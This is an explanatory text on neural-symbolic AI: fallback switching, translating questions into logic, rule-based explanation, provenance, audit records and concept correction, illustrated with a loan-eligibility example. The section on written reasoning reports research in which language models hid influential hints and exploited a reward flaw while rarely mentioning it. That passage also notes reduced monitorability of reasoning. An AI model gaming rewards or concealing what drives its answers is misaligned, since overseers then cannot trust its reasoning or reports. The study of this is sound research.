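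Phan and colleagues used distances to obstacles to decide whether a network or a fallback controls a simulated rover. When the rover moves at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. The network resumes only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another switch to the fallback for the next four steps.

According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex design avoided the problem by leaving the complex controller off until a person turned it back on. The corridor rover's rules similarly require a human operator to acknowledge a full stop before the network resumes. This approach suits rare emergencies, but a lender whose system switched several times a day would need someone on call.

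Handing control back makes more sense if the network has improved in the meantime. In Phan and colleagues' system, the network keeps proposing actions while the fallback is in control. A program simulates these actions, penalises the unrecoverable ones and retrains the network. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. After retraining on those episodes, the network alone proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these figures do not measure how well the network would do with a different layout.

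### When the fallback does not fit

Phan and colleagues also simulated an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The pump cannot remove insulin from the body, so its fallback can only stop dosing, and the monitor has to catch an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. The condition they used protects only against low blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar is rising after a meal, switching off the pump satisfies that condition but makes the patient worse.

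The lender's checklist could fail in the same way. If it requires a certificate from an employer, a self-employed applicant can never pass. Handing such cases to the checklist would protect the lender from bad loans but also turn away sound borrowers. A proof that the checklist never approves an applicant with a prior default would not rule this out.

The fallback is sometimes a simple manoeuvre, such as the predefined roll and pull that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. When a simple fallback isn't enough, engineers may want a more capable one that they cannot verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with checks at run time and prove that the whole arrangement is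 safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. However, the checks have to finish on time, which is hard to guarantee on a small on-board computer.

Having several fallbacks can also help, but it adds handovers. In the robot tests, all three breaches at a look-ahead of 10 steps occurred with both settings available. Jäger and colleagues trace the breaches to moments when control passed directly to the faster setting during a recovery.

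### Translating a question into logic

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want to use Simplex for robots and vehicles that rely on large language and vision models. They separate capability from authority by letting the learned part propose anything but applying its proposals only while the monitored conditions hold. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment of its own.

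The same idea can work for software that doesn't control a moving machine. An unverified program can sort a list quickly, and a small checker can confirm that the result contains the same items in the right order. If the check fails, a slow but verified program can sort the list again. This works because checking a sorted list is easy. An answer in ordinary language has no such test, so hybrid systems first translate the question into logic, where a solver can derive or check the answer.

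Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) gave an early and influential version in *Logic-LM*. A language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver derives the answer, and a final step puts that answer back into words. For the lender, the problem might be: "A default in the court record or the credit file is a prior default. Applicants with a stable income and no prior default are eligible. Dana has a stable income and neither record shows a default. Is Dana eligible?" A translation could read:

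- CourtDefault(x) → PriorDefault(x)
- CreditDefault(x) → PriorDefault(x)
- StableIncome(x) ∧ ¬PriorDefault(x) → Eligible(x)
- StableIncome(Dana), ¬CourtDefault(Dana), ¬CreditDefault(Dana)
- Question: Eligible(Dana)?

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A logic programming language treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so it finds no prior default for Dana and answers yes. A solver for classical logic leaves the question open, because the first two rules do not exclude a default from some third source. To get a yes from this solver, the translation has to state that a prior default exists *only* if one of the two records shows it, which the English wording leaves to common sense.

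Across five sets of logic problems, Pan and colleagues reported average improvements of 39.2% over language models that answered directly and 18.4% over models that reasoned step by step in words. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Translations that fail and translations that mislead

Some translations fail to parse. If the model leaves out a bracket or gives a predicate too many arguments, the solver returns an error message. Logic-LM passes the message back to the language model, which tries again. If the repairs fail, the system can fall back on the language model's own reasoning. Control then passes from the part that follows explicit rules to the part that does not, which is the reverse of Simplex. A lender using such a system would need to know whether the solver or the language model had produced each answer.

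A translation that parses but has the wrong meaning is more dangerous, because the solver raises no error. Suppose the policy reads "applicants are eligible only if their income is stable", and the model writes StableIncome(x) → Eligible(x), which reverses the implication. The solver will validly derive from this rule that any applicant with a stable income is eligible, even one with three defaults.

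Zheng and colleagues propose checking each generated formula for correct syntax, consistent types, freedom from contradiction, a traceable link to the original requirement, and agreement with the system's observed behavior. The reversed rule would pass the first three checks. A clerk might notice the mistake by comparing the rule with the sentence in the policy. Running the rule on past files might also reveal it, by showing that the rule approved applicants whom the officers had refused because of their defaults.

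Whether translation helps depends heavily on the task. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models and found that having them write input for a solver raised accuracy by as much as 34.8% on logical tasks and lowered it by as much as 44.5% on factual ones. A solver can work out what follows from a set of facts, but it cannot supply a missing fact or correct a false one. The paper also found that a common uncertainty measure based on token probabilities failed to identify the bad translations, so the confidence gates described earlier would miss many of them.

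### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that applies this approach to written policies. Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, test a chatbot's answer against a set of formal rules. Setting it up and running it involves these steps:

1. The customer uploads a policy document, such as the lender's rules on eligibility.
2. A language model extracts variables, each with a type and a description in plain language, and writes the rules that connect them.
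3. People review the result. They can edit the rules and descriptions, and run test questions for which they know the right verdict.
4. At run time, language models translate the user's question and the chatbot's answer into the policy's variables, more than once.
5. If enough of the translations agree, a solver checks the answer against the rules and the service returns a verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning |
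|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and the stated facts imply the answer |
| Invalid | The rules and the stated facts contradict the answer |
| Satisfiable | The answer may be true or false, depending on facts not stated |
| Impossible | The stated facts conflict with the rules, or the rules with each other |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree |
| Too complex | The input exceeds what the service can process |
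| No translations | The service could not express the input in the policy's variables |

If a chatbot told Dana "you are eligible because your income is stable", the verdict should be "satisfiable", since the answer depends on defaults that nobody has mentioned. The chatbot could then ask about them. The customer's software has to decide what to do with each verdict because the service does not block the answer, so the lender still has to write the switching rule.

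Comparing several translations helps catch meaning errors, because two independent translations are less likely to contain the same mistake. It helps less when the sentence is misleading and every translation gets it wrong in the same way. It also cannot detect an error in the stored rules. If the review in step 3 missed the reversed rule about stable income, the service would certify wrong answers as valid.

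Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system of this design and reports a more precise measure, *soundness* above 99%, which means that out of 1,000 answers that do not follow from the policy, the system would certify fewer than ten. Soundness does not measure the share of good answers that the system certifies, and a checker that never returned "valid" would have perfect soundness. A lender would need to know that share as well, because every good answer without a certificate goes to an officer or back to the chatbot. Both published figures come from Amazon, so the lender would also need to measure them on its own policy.

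### Who decides to switch

The simplest arrangement leaves the choice to a person. An officer can send a file to the checklist, or turn the network back on after a fault. This needs no monitor, but the person has to notice the problem and have time to act, so it won't work for the car at 20 m/s.

A fixed rule such as the 42 m threshold is fast, and engineers can verify it. Such a rule can also use confidence, as Chow's rule does when it refers an uncertain case. But it responds only to conditions that someone anticipated and the monitor can observe. Zheng and colleagues add that a threshold set from test results still rests on empirical evidence, even if the surrounding rule has a formal proof.

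A third option is to choose between the two procedures case by case. SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", is inspired by the psychological distinction between quick intuition and deliberate reasoning. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience. A *metacognitive* module, which assesses the system's own reasoning, then checks whether the fast solver has been confident and successful enough on similar problems to accept the answer at once. If not, the module estimates whether a slower, more deliberate solver would improve the answer enough to justify the extra time.

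*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation in Constrained Environments* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) tested SOFAI on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding penalties for certain squares and moves. The combined system balanced decision quality against decision time better than either the fast or the slow solver alone. It relied on the slow solver at first and used the fast one more as it gained experience.

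*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes SOFAI-LM, a later version that uses a language model as the fast solver. The metacognitive module checks each attempt, returns specific feedback, and calls a slower reasoning model only if repeated attempts fail. On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, and on repairing faulty code, SOFAI-LM often matched or beat the reasoning model alone in less time. Because the slow solver is also a learned model, SOFAI-LM's reliability comes from checking the answers, which is easy in both tasks.

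This kind of chooser suits a lender that wants to save its officers' time on routine files. It accepts a fast answer when the expected benefit of further work is too small, so it allows some errors by design. Simplex requires engineers to verify the switching logic as well as the fallback, because wrongly staying with the learned controller would cancel the fallback's protection. A lender could combine the two by using a SOFAI-style chooser to allocate ordinary files and a fixed rule to send every file with a certified default to the checklist.

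## Recording why an inference was made

The lender may later have to justify a decision to the applicant or an auditor, whichever procedure made it. A program that applies explicit rules can help by recording its steps as it takes them. The classic example is MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections. Its users could type WHY to learn why it had asked a question and HOW to learn how it had reached a conclusion.

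### WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that concluded something about identity. One of them concluded, with a strength of 0.8, that a spherical organism with a negative gram stain (a standard dye test for bacteria) was *Neisseria*. If a rule needed a missing fact, the program made finding it a new goal and either applied further rules or asked the doctor.

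*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program recorded this process in a *history tree*. Each node holds a goal and the question or rules that the program used to pursue it. For each rule, the tree records whether it succeeded and, if not, why it failed. The program answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down it.

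In the sample consultation, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule that led to the question, rule 37. Three of its conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level and shows that the program needs the family to determine the organism's identity. The doctor then types HOW to see how the program established two of the conditions. It had inferred the one about oxygen from rule 27. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

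The lender's three rules would support the same kind of dialogue. If the program asks a clerk whether the credit file shows a default, the clerk could enter WHY to see the second rule and its conclusion, "prior default". Entering WHY again would show the third rule and its conclusion, "eligible".

Applicants are more likely to ask why the lender did *not* find them eligible. MYCIN explained why it had not reached a conclusion by finding the rules that would have produced that conclusion and reporting why they had failed. For a refused applicant, the answer might be that the third rule failed on the condition "no prior default". The lender can give this answer only if it records failed rules as well as successful ones.

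MYCIN printed the same rules that it had run. The rules were built from a library of 60 basic components, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule into English without anyone writing a description of it.

### Clancey's objection

The history tree does not contain the justification for rule 37 itself. William Clancey ran into this problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The main example in his paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN's rule base contained only the age and the prohibition. MYCIN translated WHY as a question about which rule contained the current goal and what that rule concluded, and it had no information for answering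 any other kind of why question.

A user who doesn't know the reason for a rule cannot judge when to make an exception. A doctor who knows that children aren't given tetracycline because it stains their teeth might still prescribe it if a child's life depended on it. A loan officer who doesn't know why the lender counts credit-file defaults cannot judge whether a default from a disputed phone bill should count.

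Clancey found other gaps of this kind. One rule required that a patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's writers included the age condition only because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, but in a trace it looks like a medical criterion. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for the order of its questions.

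It is not obvious how much more a rule base should contain. Expanding the tetracycline rule one step at a time soon leads to the chemistry of bonding. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches a concept they already know, such as an undesirable change to the body. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the general course of an infection. For example, it explained the rule about alcoholism by describing how organisms from the mouth can reach an alcoholic's lungs. But he doubted that MYCIN should diagnose patients by reasoning through those steps, because doctors cannot observe many of them directly. This suggests storing the reason alongside the rule instead of adding it to the chain of inference.

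In 1975 Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought it would have been more accurate to call them representations of what three named doctors knew. He also stopped seeing the missing reasons as objective proof that a rule is correct. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes them as a design rationale, which helps later readers understand why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it. A lender could easily keep such a rationale by attaching an author, a date and a reason to each rule.

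In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) set a higher standard, under which repeated why-questions should end in first principles or accepted facts, with a known source for every step. They say that Cyc, a very large rule-based system that Lenat had led since the 1980s, can supply this line of reasoning for audit. This is a developer's claim in a position paper, and Clancey's example suggests that "first principles" may not be a definite stopping point.

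### Provenance as algebra

Database researchers found a more compact record than the history tree, which suits one program's way of searching. Their record does not depend on the order in which a program tries its rules. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) labels every input fact with a variable and gives each conclusion an algebraic expression built from those variables. It multiplies the labels of facts that a rule uses together and adds the expressions for different derivations of the same conclusion.

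In the loan example, either record is enough for a prior default, so its provenance is

court + credit.

Suppose the lender adds a rule that sends an application to a senior officer if there is a prior default and the loan is large. The provenance of "senior review" is then

(court + credit) × large = court × large + credit × large.

The expanded form lists the two derivations. One uses the court record and the size of the loan, and the other uses the credit file and the size of the loan.

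An earlier method, why-provenance, recorded only the set of facts that contributed to a conclusion. Under the lender's current rules, the set for "prior default" is {court, credit}. A more lenient lender that required a default in *both* records would get the same set, but its expression would be court × credit. The difference matters if the credit-file entry turns out to be false. Setting "credit" to zero leaves "court" in the first expression and zero in the second, so the conclusion survives only under the first policy. (This makes provenance useful for deletion too, as Green and colleagues noted in 2007.)

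A *semiring* is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the familiar laws of arithmetic, but it need not allow subtraction or division. Green and colleagues prove that a program can compute the expression once and then evaluate it in any semiring where the order of multiplication does not matter, with the same result as using that semiring's values from the start. For an applicant with a default in both records, the expression court + credit gives the first two results below. The third uses the probabilities from the original example.

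| Quantity | Values for court and credit | Meaning of "+" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | true, true | or | true |
| Number of derivations | 1, 1 | ordinary addition | 2 |
| Probability | events with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 | at least one of the events occurs | 0.6 |

In the last row, the values are events, and the program works out the probability only at the end. As in DeepProbLog, adding 0.2 and 0.5 would count the overlap twice.

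Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong answer. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, a conclusion has provenance 2p², which means it has two derivations and each uses the fact p twice. If p has probability 0.6, this gives 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. The correct answer is 0.6, because the conclusion holds exactly when p does. Ordinary arithmetic is reliable only if the alternative derivations exclude each other and the facts within each derivation are distinct and independent.

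This algebra also has no operation for "not", so it covers "prior default" but not "eligible", which requires that there be no prior default. If rules can refer to their own conclusions, a conclusion may have infinitely many derivations. A rule that links an applicant to anyone who shares an address with a linked person could do this. Green and colleagues extend the method to such rules by allowing infinite sums.

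### What Scallop leaves out

Scallop, one of the frameworks that Sinha and colleagues timed, uses provenance to connect neural networks to rules. *Scallop* (2023) describes a version that adds a "not" operation and lets the programmer write the rules once and choose separately how to combine the values attached to the facts. One built-in choice uses the larger value for "or", the smaller value for "and", and 1 − x for "not". For the applicant with readings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 0.5 for both "prior default" and "eligible", whereas the exact probability of "eligible" is 0.36. *Scallop* describes these values as approximations, not true probabilities. An auditor who saw only the rules and the readings could not tell which method had produced a stored score.

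Another choice is Scallop's time-saving shortcut of keeping only the most probable derivations, or *proofs*. In 2021, Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Scallop*, set out the procedure:

1. Each input fact starts with one proof, which contains only that fact.
2. When a rule joins two facts with "and", the program combines each proof of the first with each proof of the second and discards any combination that contradicts itself.
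3. When a conclusion has alternative derivations, the program pools their proofs.
4. After each of these operations, it ranks the proofs by probability and keeps only the top k, where the user chooses k.
5. At the end, it uses weighted model counting to compute the probability that at least one of the remaining proofs holds.

One question about a photograph also required general knowledge about animals. It had 2,619 proofs, and answering it exactly took 14 minutes. With k = 3, the program generated 39 proofs and took half a second.

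For the loan applicant, "prior default" has two proofs: the court record, with probability 0.2, and the credit file, with probability 0.5. With k = 1, Scallop keeps only the credit file and gives "prior default" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Huang and colleagues prove that the error is at most the total probability of the discarded proofs, which is 0.2 here. Using 0.5, the lender would calculate eligibility as 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 instead of 0.36.

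The court record would also be missing from the derivation, so an officer reading it would believe that the credit file was the only evidence of a prior default. If the applicant then proved the credit-file entry wrong, the officer might expect the prior default to disappear, although the court record still supports it with probability 0.2.

Training can tolerate such omissions. On sums of two digits, Huang and colleagues report 97.5% accuracy with k = 1 and 96.3% with k = 10. On sums of four digits, where a single answer can have hundreds of proofs, accuracy was only 47% with k = 1 but 95% with k = 3. They recommend a higher k in training, where it helps the network learn, and a lower one afterwards to save time. A lender that needs complete records, however, has a reason to use a high k, or exact counting, for each decision it may have to defend.

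Scallop can output the proofs it kept. To get them, the programmer selects a debugging mode and gives each input fact an identifying number, according to Scallop's *Debugging Proofs*. This mode is meant for programmers looking for mistakes, so a lender would still have to store its output and translate it for officers.

### What to keep

A record of a decision should let someone else repeat the decision. In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano review 273 studies on symbolic explanations of neural networks. They give rule paths, reports of violated constraints and links to versions as examples of the minimum an audit needs. A usable record for the lender's system would contain at least the following.

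| Item | For this applicant |
|---|---|
| Input | The application file, court record and credit file as the system received them |
| Model version | An identifier for the exact network, including its weights |
| Symbol readings | Income stable 0.9, court default 0.2, credit-file default 0.5 |
| Rule version | The three rules in force that day, with their authors and reasons |
| Derivation | "Prior default" from court + credit (0.6), then "eligible" (0.36), by exact counting with the readings treated as independent |
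| Gate decision | Referred to an officer, because the likelier class had probability 0.64 and the threshold was 0.7 |
| Human changes | Any reading or decision the officer changed, with the old value, new value, name, time and reason |

An auditor can use this record to check the decision in two stages. Running the stored network on the stored input should reproduce the three readings, and applying the stored rules to those readings should reproduce the 0.36. If the second stage fails, the fault lies in the rules or the software that runs them. If both stages succeed but the applicant still has a valid complaint, the cause may be a wrong document, a misreading by the network or a bad rule.

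The record needs the versions because both components change. If a clerk deletes the second rule in March, a refusal from February will look like an error to anyone who checks it against the current rules. The record also needs the officer's changes because an auditor could otherwise mistake them for the network's output. The record is itself personal data, so the lender must find it too when it has to delete an applicant's information.

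### Where the symbolic record ends

The derivation in this record is *faithful*, meaning it describes the calculation that actually produced the result. But it starts from the network's reading of 0.5 for a credit-file default and does not show how the network arrived at that figure. The network may have found an ambiguous entry in the file or reacted to the applicant's postcode. Marra and colleagues make this distinction and suggest studying the network by other methods, such as tracing the internal circuits that produce an output.

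They also qualify the common claim that hybrid systems are interpretable by design. The symbols must have the same meaning in the network as they do for the user, and the symbolic reasoning must not be too complex. An officer can follow three rules, but a complete list of 2,619 proofs, though faithful, would be almost useless to read.

If the lender applies its policy only as a soft constraint, no rules run when the network decides on a new file, so the decision leaves no such record. The lender could fit a decision tree to the network's outputs afterwards and give applicants the path through the tree as a reason. About 29% of the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed extract rules from trained networks in a similar way. This requires no retraining, but the tree only approximates the network and can become less accurate as the network or its inputs change. Even when the tree and the network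 reach the same result for an applicant, they may do so for different reasons.

### Written reasoning in language models

A language model can produce text that resembles MYCIN's explanations. Given Dana's application, it might write that her income is stable, that neither record shows a default and that she is therefore eligible. Many current models write out such steps before they answer. The steps can affect the answer, because the model processes its own earlier text as it continues. But anything else in the prompt can affect the answer too, and the steps may leave it out.

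In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured the answer and a statement that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access. The researchers selected cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, which is good evidence that it had used the hint. On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

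In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six tasks, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These percentages probably do not apply to every task. A model can copy a hint without writing any working, but it may depend more on its written steps when it has to work through a long calculation. Both models are also old now, but the problem persists in newer ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* reported reduced monitorability for the company's flagship model, meaning that observers are less able to detect what the model is doing, for instance by reading its reasoning.

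If the lender stored a model's written reasoning as the grounds for a decision, the text might discuss only income and defaults even though a union payment on the bank statement had influenced the result. A mention of the payment would still give an investigator useful evidence, but the absence of one would be much weaker evidence that the payment had no influence.

Written reasoning alone does not meet Mättas and colleagues' definition of a neuro-symbolic system. If the model also translates the case into logic, a solver can confirm that "Dana is eligible" follows from the stated facts and rules. This does not show that the language model reached the conclusion that way, but that doesn't matter if the lender bases its decision on the solver's result. The record then has to include the translation so that someone can check it.

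### Whether explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation is useful to an officer only if it helps the officer decide better, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants in the research they reviewed, and they recommend such studies for high-stakes uses. Clancey's experience with GUIDON is an early warning, since he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

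*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa et al., 2021) compared rule-based explanations with explanations that used similar examples, in a system that advised on diabetes self-management. Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither kind led to better decisions than advice without an explanation. Both kinds also seemed to persuade people to follow the advice when it was wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the explanations covered only the details of a single decision and left out the underlying reasons, which is close to Clancey's objection.

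This is one experiment in one setting, and the participants' task differed from checking a loan file. An officer can compare "credit file shows default" with the credit file, whereas a person given advice about a dose may have nothing to check it against. The lender could test whether seeing the derivation helps by giving officers old files in which the network had misread a document. Half the officers would see the derivation and half only the score, and the lender would compare how many errors each group caught and how many correct results each overturned.

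### Logging and explanation under the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets special requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it works in use.

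Article 12 sets detailed minimum contents for logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It does not require a lender to log symbol readings or derivations. A log of times, versions and faults might therefore satisfy much of the article without showing why the system refused a particular applicant.

Article 86 applies when an organisation uses the output of most kinds of high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of its main elements. For a refused applicant, this could include the finding of a prior default, the records that supported it and the officer's part in the result. The article does not specify how far the lender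 must explain the network's reading of those records.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 12 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect, because its chapter has a general start date of 2 August 2026 but the right it creates depends on the system being high-risk. Until December 2027, an applicant may therefore have a stronger claim under data protection law than under Article 86, since data protection law already requires "meaningful information" about the logic of some fully automated decisions.

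## Correcting the concepts a system reasons with

An officer who checks the record of a decision may find that the network misread a document. For the applicant with a 0.36 chance of being eligible, the reading most worth checking is the 0.5 for "credit file shows default". The officer can check the credit file and correct that reading, but the correction helps only if the symbol's meaning matches its name.

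### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied systems in which a network predicts a fixed list of named concepts and a second part computes the answer from those concepts alone. A concept here is the same as a symbol, and Marra and colleagues compare neural predicates to this kind of bottleneck. The lender's hybrid has the same structure, but the lender wrote the second part by hand, while Koh and colleagues trained theirs. Koh and colleagues also had labels for every concept as well as for the answers.

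They tested two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features that radiologists had recorded, such as bone spurs. In the other, it identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- *independent*, in which the second part learns from the true concepts;
- *sequential*, in which the second part learns from the finished first part's predictions;
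- *joint*, in which both parts learn together and a chosen weight sets how much concept errors count.

| Training | Typical x-ray error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. On the birds, it added between two and seven percentage points of error.

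### A concept intervention

In the loan example, an officer who finds no default in the credit file makes a concept intervention by replacing the reading of 0.5 with 0. The solver then recomputes eligibility as 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0) = 0.72.

With the thresholds from Chow's rule, the lender approves applicants above 0.7, so the correction turns a referral into an approval. If the officer had found a default, eligibility would have dropped to 0 and the lender would have refused. Checking the credit file settles this case either way. Confirming a clean court record would raise eligibility only to 0.45, and confirming the income only to 0.40, so the case would stay with the officer.

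The 0.72 still rests on the assumption that the two records are independent. If every court default also appeared in the credit file, a clean credit file would rule out a court default, and eligibility should be 0.9. Replacing one reading does not update the other, so the lender would need a rule or model that connects them.

### How much corrections help

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always knew the true value of a concept. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups in random order. They had to correct several groups to get a large gain, probably because many of the corrections were irrelevant to the bird in question. They call the bird results optimistic, because real people make mistakes and birds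 of one species do not all look alike.

The benefit of corrections also depended on how the model was trained. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the others. It was the most accurate once all ten x-ray concepts were set to their true values, which its second part had learned from. One joint model was trained with very little weight on concept errors. Its readings matched the named concepts less well, and correcting them made the grades slightly worse. Corrections also helped less when the second part was a simple weighted sum, although accuracy beforehand was similar, and the researchers could not explain why. A lender therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether corrections will work, and has to test them on old files.

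### Deferring single concepts

Officers do not have time to check every symbol, and they misread documents too. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept and the final answer its own "defer" output, and trains each output with a learning-to-defer loss.

In one example, the model was given a photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass. It deferred 5 of the 112 attributes to a person, including some for parts of the bird that were hard to see. It named the right species using the person's labels for those five, but would have named the wrong one without them. For the lender, this would mean asking an officer one question about the credit file instead of handing over the whole application.

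On the full set of bird photographs, however, a model that could defer concepts did no better than one that could defer only the final answer. The simulated people labelled attributes unreliably, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%.

Deferring the final answer to a person also helps when the list of concepts is incomplete. In a task with everyday images, the listed concepts were not enough to tell a deer from a cat. When deferral carried no penalty, a model that could defer both concepts and answers reached 98% accuracy and passed about 18% of the final answers to a person. Models that could defer only concepts or only answers reached 91% to 92%. Similarly, an officer would have to take over the decision in a case with a disputed default, because the lender's rules have no symbol for it.

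### Language models with a concept layer

A language model needs far more concepts than the ten used for knee x-rays, because text can be about almost anything. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with more than 33,000 named concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

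At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns this list into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits the list into a sum:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model formed in training, and ε is the remainder. The last layer only computes weighted sums, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual concepts and from ε.

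The named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the scores. This figure does not show how much comes from the named concepts alone, which are the only ones a person can recognise and correct. Madsen and colleagues kept ε because the model was noticeably less capable without it. Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a side channel prevents a clean correction, because it may carry information about the concept the person is trying to change.

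A person controls Steerling-8B by *steering*, which strengthens or weakens a concept while the model generates text. To strengthen a concept, the program adds the concept's learned list of numbers to the model's internal numbers at several layers. To weaken it, the program can subtract the list instead, but simple subtraction can make unrelated words more likely, as "breakpoints" became when Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing. They now lower only the scores of words associated with the concept.

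Steering worked only partly after the main phase of training. In a test of 72 concepts, another language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a written instruction did (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much less fluent (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this partial success to the lack of steering during training, and they added a training phase that penalises the model when it fails to respond to an added concept.

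An outside test found little benefit for correcting mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom had an urgent problem. It detected 51 of them. They then steered 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard and examined the 132 urgent cases that physicians had written for the test. The best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Steering randomly chosen concepts instead corrected 26 and spoiled 29, and the difference between the two approaches was not statistically significant.

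This is a poor result for a safety tool, though the test differs from an officer correcting a reading. In the test, a program chose the concepts using statistical associations, and the best setting turned the hazard concepts *off*. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but Guide Labs built a general library, which may not have matched the hazards well. The model may also have changed since the test, which Basu and colleagues ran five months before Guide Labs published its paper.

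### Making a correction last

A concept intervention changes one decision. Unless someone also changes the network, it will misread the next similar credit file in the same way. One option is to save each correction as a training label. Unlike the label "eligible", the label "no default in this credit file" identifies exactly which symbol was wrong. But officers correct only the files they see, mostly those on which the network was unsure, so these labels would cover few of its confident mistakes.

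A person can also correct a whole class of cases with a new rule. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, demonstrated this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier that labelled a quagga as a zebra. (The quagga was a brown, striped relative of the horse and is now extinct.) They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 150 example images for each concept, such as stripes and the horse family, and the same number of images without it.
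2. They trained a simple classifier for each concept on the network's internal numbers, which turned the concept into a predicate with a degree of truth.
3. They checked the rule "any striped member of the horse family is a zebra" on 3,000 images. Its degree of truth was 0.98, which explained the mistake.
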